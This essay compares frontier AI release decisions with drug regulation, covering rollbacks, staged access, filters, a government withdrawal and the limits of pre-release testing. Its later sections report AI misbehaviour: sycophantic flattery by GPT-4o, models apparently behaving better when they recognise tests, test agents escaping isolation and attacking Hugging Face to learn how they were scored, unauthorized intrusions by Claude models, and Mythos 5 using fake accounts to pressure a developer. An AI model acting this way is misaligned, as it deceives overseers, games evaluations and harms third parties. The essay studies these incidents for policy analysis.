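OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Users complained within days, and the cause was fairly obvious because the model had just changed. OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April, three days after the release, whereas a dangerous drug typically stays on sale for years. By 29 April it had finished for free users and expected to finish for paying users within hours, according to The Decoder (2025).

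OpenAI rolled back the GPT‑4o update very quickly, but *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days probably exposed an enormous number of people. Users could also see the flattery more easily than the serious harm. If the model's encouragement led someone to quit their job or stop taking medication, restoring the old version did not undo that.

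OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, but this did not prevent the problem. Those users seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company also blamed itself for giving too much weight in training to users' thumbs-up ratings, which misled it much as CD4 counts misled AIDS researchers. The ratings were quick to collect and usually rose when the product improved, but they could also rise because people like being flattered.

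### Published weights

OpenAI could restore the old model because it ran GPT-4o on its own servers. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute noted that if a model is open source, "you can't roll these things back". Once a lab publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The lab usually can't see what people do with their copies, so harm is hard to trace, and the lab has no way to stop it.

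A lab can publish weights in stages. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator, releasing larger and larger versions between February and November while it looked for misuse, of which it found no strong evidence. OpenAI learned something from each release before making the next, but it could not take any of them back. A safer order is to run the model on the lab's own servers first and publish the weights only after months of ordinary use. Ordinary use would not reveal what people might do after removing the safeguards, so someone has to test that separately.

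Being able to switch a model off also creates a risk that someone will do so by mistake. People who hold a copy of the weights can keep working whatever the lab or a government decides.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview was closer to expanded access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. It did not plan a general release, because the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Automated tools had missed one 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg despite running the faulty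 line five million times.

Hacking falls far short of all three conditions. A company may not discover a break-in for months, it may never learn which AI model the attacker used, and nobody can recall stolen data. Anthropic therefore had good reason to choose the users in advance instead of waiting to see who misused the model. Drug regulators sometimes do the same. When the FDA finally approved thalidomide in 1998, for a complication of leprosy, it required doctors, pharmacists and patients to register, and women who could become pregnant to use contraception.

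The programmer Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, thought that giving them extra time was "a reasonable trade-off". By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But a flaw remains a risk until someone repairs it, and repairs had become the bottleneck. The head start was also temporary, since Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such tools.

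Limiting access to Mythos did not keep out all unauthorized users. A few members of a private online forum got in on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They were still using it two weeks later, though not for hacking, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The episode seems to have done little damage, but a criminal group could have used the same route.

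Anthropic also learned much more from the first stage about the model's benefits than about its dangers. Apple's security staff have no wish to attack hospitals, so their use of the model doesn't show what criminals would do with it. To release the model more widely, Anthropic needed filters (separate AI systems that block dangerous requests), and it planned to test new filters on a less dangerous model first.

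### Fable 5 and the order to withdraw it

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that passed risky requests to an older model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, the version for vetted organisations, had some of the filters removed. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats all the filters. None had found one, though Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards it. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could look for misuse. Watching for suspicious requests partly makes up for the difficulty of tracing an attack from its victims.

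The US government's directive against use by foreign nationals arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic shut off both versions for all customers that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). No drug regulator could remove a medicine from every patient's home that quickly.

Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It said the government had evidence of only one narrow jailbreak, which had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no lab could release a new model under that standard. But Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself considered the unfiltered version too dangerous for the public, so if people can easily get past Fable's filters, Fable is dangerous too.

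Both arguments are sound, but they rest on different assumptions about how much of the model's hacking ability the jailbreak unlocked. Anthropic's description suggests it unlocked very little, though Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government's letter gave no details.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let some organisations use Mythos 5 again, and that Fable 5 was back online worldwide by 1 July. Anthropic promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would have been useful in June, because a power to withdraw products works much better when everyone knows beforehand what would justify using it.

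Anthropic has kept the two-version arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with access limited to vetted security teams and life scientists. Release is staged by user and task, so a biologist with access can get help that the public version refuses.

### The pause on general release

In November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its filters against misuse, which it had found did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. The company had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the announcement but conflates the release pause with the six-week training delay, a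 separate measure.

In June, Anthropic had judged its filters robust enough for Fable 5. The later judgement is consistent with that, because letting through one dangerous request in a thousand matters more when the model can do more damage. The public can keep using Fable 5.2 until the pause ends, which limits the benefit lost by waiting.

The pause is easier to justify than a similar hold on the GPT-4o update would have been, because OpenAI could undo most of that mistake within days. If a new model helps someone break into a power company, Anthropic can cut off the attacker's account and withdraw the model, but the attacker will already be inside the network.

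## The argument from drug lag to AI labs, premise by premise

Critics of safety review often take only a sentence or two to argue from the delayed approval of beta-blockers to a conclusion about chatbots. Their full argument has five premises, four of which are about medicines.

### The case for testing less

1. Safety review delays good products.
2. The delay does more harm than the review prevents.
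3. Reviewers lean towards delay.
4. Faster review costs little safety.
5. Frontier AI models are like drugs in these respects.

Therefore, frontier labs should test their models faster, or test them less.

The strongest recent version of the argument is *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), an essay prompted by Kevin Hassett's remark that AI models should be proven safe, as drugs are. For the first premise, the critics cite the slow approval of propranolol and COVID tests, and the years when the FDA kept home genetic tests from giving people health information. For the second, they cite estimates that beta-blocker delays cost thousands of lives a year. For the third, they argue that officials are blamed for a drug's unexpected effects but not for the "invisible graveyard" of people who die because a drug was delayed.

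They give almost no support for the fourth premise. They describe the harm caused by delay, but not which harmful drugs a faster FDA would have approved, so anyone who wants to complete the argument has to use the studies of the 1992 fee law.

Their treatment of the fifth premise is odd because they use the FDA's record to predict what would happen to AI, which assumes that models resemble drugs, but then stress that models "aren't pills". Models have countless uses and often last only 10 to 15 months. They think these differences make delay even worse, since a late drug hurts patients with one disease while a late model could slow the whole economy. They may be right, but the FDA's record on drugs can't show whether these differences make delay worse.

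The conclusion also goes further than the essay. The critics oppose a legal requirement for approval but support voluntary testing, common standards and early access for people who defend computer networks. Two of their other objections, that approval favours big companies and that it may violate the First Amendment, apply only to government rules. A lab could agree with the whole essay and still test every model for three weeks. But the critics also want any safety evaluation to count the benefits lost while people wait, and a lab that did this might sometimes stop testing sooner.

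### The case for testing more

People who want more caution can build an opposite argument from the same history:

1. A few wrongful releases do enough harm to outweigh a great many good ones.
2. Testing before release prevents some of them.
3. Reviewers who decide just before a deadline make more mistakes.
4. Frontier AI models are like drugs in these respects.

Therefore, labs should test for longer, and should not let a launch date decide when testing stops.

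Vioxx is the main evidence for the first premise, torcetrapib and the CoStar stent for the second, and the bunching of approvals before user-fee deadlines for the third. The fourth premise, that AI is comparable to drugs, is the same as the critics' fifth. Someone who rejects that comparison to avoid the lesson of beta-blockers therefore has to give up the lesson of Vioxx too.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. A lab could hire more testers and finish sooner, as the FDA did after 1992, and still wait for the results before announcing a launch date.

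### The premises about medicines

The first premise is true, although companies' decisions and the trials account for much of the delay. The critics also overstate their best example. The FDA approved propranolol for angina in 1973, but they write that it took until 1978 to approve the drug for high blood pressure and angina.

Nobody has established the second premise. Peltzman showed that far fewer new drugs appeared after 1962, but he didn't show what the missing drugs were worth, and a single drug like Vioxx can turn a net benefit into a net harm. The third premise is true of some drugs and false of others, depending largely on whether patients or companies can complain.

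The fourth premise has reasonable support for drugs, except for decisions made just before a deadline. But the evidence is about the time the FDA spent reviewing the results of finished trials. The 1992 law shortened the wait for a decision, but companies still had to run the trials. An AI lab has no separate review stage, because its pre-release evaluation is the trial. Cutting that testing from three weeks to one is closer to shortening the last phase of a drug trial, and the studies of faster review didn't test whether that is safe.

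### Whether a regulator could approve a model like a drug

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask what made drug approval workable and whether those conditions hold for frontier AI. Carpenter also led the studies of the FDA's deadlines. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They take no position on whether the system's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

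Such a system needs an identifiable product. A drug is a particular molecule, so evidence from thousands of patients accumulates. Developers and customers can change a model by training it further or connecting it to new tools, and it is unclear how large a change makes it a new product. For example, the versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested handled dangerous DNA requests in opposite ways. Testing every version would take too long, but testing one version may reveal little about the next.

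The regulator must also be able to measure the risks. After decades of study, researchers can detect drug-induced liver damage and estimate how often it happens. Nobody has comparable indicators for an AI catastrophe, and Carpenter and Ezell think this may be the biggest obstacle.

Finally, the regulator has to be able to see the testing. The FDA learns of a drug trial before it begins and sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company. It keeps company secrets confidential, but it doesn't need the company's permission to see them. Outsiders see an AI lab's tests only if the lab lets them. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

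Even the FDA sees less of what companies do once it has approved their drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

These are good reasons to doubt that an FDA for AI would work today, but they don't justify less testing by labs. If nobody can measure the risk, the critics can't show that testing prevents little harm. Carpenter and Ezell also think the obstacles may be temporary, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop, but they worry that a catastrophe could happen before regulators had learned enough to prevent it.

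Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, is more optimistic and proposes a scheme based on how the United States certifies aircraft. It would apply to any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computing power:

| Stage | What the regulator does | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Authorises the training run | Describes the model, its expected abilities and its security |
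| During training | Lists the requirements for release | Plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one |
| After training | Checks the results | Runs the experiments |
| Release | Issues a card stating how the company may deploy the model | Keeps up the required safety measures |

The company would know what it had to prove before it saw the results, unlike Anthropic when the government restricted Fable 5. But someone still has to write the requirements and find experiments that show they are met, and Salvador counts these among the five main challenges. Engineers can specify how much load a wing must bear, but nobody knows how to write an equally precise test for whether a model will deceive people.

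Salvador also points out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths from 2010 to 2024. That count is impressive, but it excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes because they happened abroad.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes a different case for approval, which is that it forces companies to produce evidence. A drug company pays for large trials because it can't sell the drug without them, whereas a rich technology company can treat a fine as an ordinary expense. Before the FDA required this research, people knew much less about how medicines worked.

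The usual calculation of forgone benefit leaves out this gain. Researchers learned from the torcetrapib trial that a drug could improve patients' cholesterol and still kill them, which was useful to anyone developing a similar drug. A lab's tests can benefit other labs in the same way, but only if the lab publishes its methods and results. AI Now, which doesn't take a side on whether to create a new agency, thinks the FDA's approach suits particular applications better than the general models underneath them. A hospital can check whether a program reads X-rays correctly, but no one can list everything that might go wrong with a general model.

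### Short model lifetimes

The critics contrast the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that a model lasts. Most of the time it takes to develop a drug is not spent on FDA review, and nobody proposes testing a model for a decade. Still, a review that met the FDA's ordinary ten-month target would take up most of the life of a model that lasted a year.

The loss is smaller than this makes it sound, because users still have the previous model. Suppose that AI becomes more useful every year by an amount worth $100 billion a year, and that labs hold every new model for three weeks. Users are then always three weeks behind, and they lose

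*$100 billion × 3 ÷ 52 = about $5.8 billion a year*

When progress is fast, users lose a lot from a fixed delay, however many models the progress is spread across and whether or not those models have short lives. If labs release five small improvements a year instead of one large one, users lose a fifth as much from each delay, but there are five times as many delays. This assumes that testing one model doesn't slow down work on the next.

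Short lifetimes also leave less time to learn from use. A new drug's safety problems typically emerge years after approval, and a model would be retired well before then. But a flaw found only in one model disappears when the lab retires that model. The short lives of models are a strong argument against trials as long as those for drugs, but a weak argument for cutting testing from three weeks to one.

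### General use

The critics are right that a general-purpose model can do good in far more places than a pill, but they mention only in brackets that the same is true of harm. If general use makes both the benefit *B* and the harm *H* ten times as large, the limit in the release rule, *p < B ÷ (B + H)*, doesn't change.

General use does limit how much of the risk a test can cover. The FDA approves a drug for stated uses in particular patients, so a trial can study those patients. A lab can test only a tiny fraction of what people will do with a model, so a test that finds no problems is less reassuring.

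But because a model has many uses, a lab can block some dangerous requests and release the model for other uses, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A drug company has no similar way to remove a side effect such as liver damage from a pill. Where such filters work well, the critics have a strong case against delaying the whole model because a few uses are dangerous.

Labs also rarely have to show how much good their models do. The critics list benefits such as reading medical scans and matching patients to trials, but they don't estimate their size. AI Now complains that policymakers ask for evidence of harm but seldom for evidence of benefit. The critics disagree with AI Now about almost everything else, but they need the same evidence, because they want evaluators to count the benefits lost through delay.

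### What a passed evaluation proves

A randomised trial assigns similar patients to a drug or a placebo by chance, so if one group does much better, the drug is very probably the reason. It also allows a simple calculation about rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has liver failure, researchers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below

*3 ÷ 3,000 = 1 in 1,000*

as long as later patients resemble those in the trial.

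A lab that runs 3,000 tests without a failure can't draw the same conclusion, because testers can only choose situations they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a patient's liver in a drug trial, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

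Testers now have to consider whether a model knew it was being evaluated when they interpret good results. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both found Claude Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because training had improved or because they knew they were being evaluated. The results are a reason to release the newer models if training had improved, but almost no reason if the models were responding to the evaluation.

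Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being seriously dangerous in real use, and that a safe model always passes the test. If a dangerous model passes only 5% of the time, a pass reduces the chance of danger to 0.6%. If a dangerous model usually detects the test and passes 80% of the time, a pass only reduces it to 8.2%. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, because the model would detect those too.

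Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a serious attempt to argue from such evidence. It covers the company's models as of July and concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. The argument combines several claims, including that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment was unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic lists as one limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

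METR staff reviewed this part of the report in October and agreed that the risk was probably low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

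This is like judging a drug safe because the dose is tiny. The judgement may be correct, but it doesn't show that a larger dose is safe, and labs increase the dose with every model. So we can't assume that Anthropic's conclusion about its July models holds for their successors. The review also appeared more than three months after the date the report covered, longer than GPT-6 Astra spent as OpenAI's newest model.

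Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access for a November review of a different risk, AI automating research. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

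Better access can't make up for weak methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, points out that no settled way exists to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra adds that training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests that companies report.

Weak tests are a problem for both the case for more testing and the case for less. If a dangerous model would pass the tests anyway, a fourth week of them would add little, and a clean result doesn't show that the caution was unnecessary. A lab in this position would do better to develop different tests, or to limit what the model can do if the tests are wrong.

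### Harm to people who never used the product

Most of a drug's side effects fall on the person who takes it and hopes to benefit from it. The AIDS protesters had a strong case for earlier access partly because they were asking to risk their own lives. But when someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital has not agreed to take that risk.

AI Now makes a similar point about less dramatic harms. AI systems are often used on people who did not buy them, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software. An employer has little reason to stop using software that works badly for applicants but saves money. Satisfied customers are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and complaints may come from people the lab has never dealt with.

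Some medicines can also harm people who don't take them. Thalidomide did its worst damage to children whose mothers took it, and overuse of antibiotics makes infections harder to treat in other people. But such harm is unusual for drugs, and it is central to the main fears about frontier AI.

This difference favours caution, but less than it first appears to, because delay also hurts people who never use the model, such as patients who would benefit from a drug it helps scientists discover. The difference mainly weakens the argument from personal choice, because a lab can't justify an early release by saying that users accepted the risk if other people will bear most of it.

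### Harms that strike many people at once

The harm from a bad drug usually builds up case by case, since one patient's liver failure doesn't cause another's. Regulators can therefore stop it partway through if they notice. Carpenter and Ezell warn that harm from AI could spread much more easily from one victim to the next, or across borders.

Suppose a million people use each of two products. The first independently injures one user in 10,000 each year, or about 100 people. The second has a 1% chance each year of an accident that injures 10,000 people at once. The expected harm is the same:

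*1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100*

*0.01 × 10,000 = 100*

But their injury records would look different. The first product would injure roughly 80 to 120 people almost every year, so investigators could soon estimate the danger. The second would have a 90% chance of going ten years without injuring anyone, and people would probably conclude it was safer.

The critics' second premise is hard to apply to AI. Economists can compare the harm from delayed drugs with the harm from bad ones because both have happened many times. AI has no such record, and a few years without a catastrophe are consistent with either a very low risk or an unacceptably high one. The lack of a record also weakens the argument for caution, because nobody can show how large the risk is.

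Fear of a catastrophe therefore can't justify unlimited delay. Carpenter and Ezell accept that imagining the end of the world doesn't by itself justify the strictest possible rule, and that regulators should consider how people would respond to a disaster. Delay can also harm many people at once. If criminals get a powerful hacking model while defenders are still waiting for theirs, many networks could be exposed together.

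Even so, of all the differences between models and drugs, harms of this kind are the strongest reason for caution. Releasing a model to a small group, or being able to withdraw it quickly, may not help much if the first serious accident is also the worst.

### Harm before release

Both arguments are about when to release a product, but some of the worst AI incidents of 2026 happened during testing. In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a set of hacking tasks. It intended to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

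Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. The agents looked for ways to cheat and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had at first described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, yet Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of those active on the agents' message board at the time quickly joined in.

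The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of the evidence. But delaying release would almost certainly not have prevented the attack. One of the models was an internal one that the public could not use. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone to about 20 customers, but OpenAI's own test agents carried out the attack.

There have been other cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four, a January incident that the company did not find until August. It then searched 481 million transcripts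 and found no others as serious. In October, XenoSpectrum reported that Mythos 5 had used fake accounts during a British government test to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

Less testing would have meant fewer of these particular incidents, but OpenAI would then have put the same models to work without knowing what they would do when given an impossible task. Labs can also make the tests safer by checking that the tasks are possible and that the agents are cut off from the internet.

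Drug regulators dealt with a similar problem after thalidomide injured American children during Merrell's supposed trials. The FDA's 30-day check before the first human trial comes years before approval, so it plays little part in complaints about drug lag. That check is a better model for preventing another Hugging Face incident than a longer wait before release. Salvador's scheme would similarly require a lab to get permission before it began training.

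The danger continues when a lab's own staff start using a model. Anthropic's Risk Report argues that some kinds of misalignment are more likely to cause a catastrophe when the company uses a model than when its customers do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If a lab withholds a model from the public for three months but lets its employees use it throughout, the delay does not reduce these risks.
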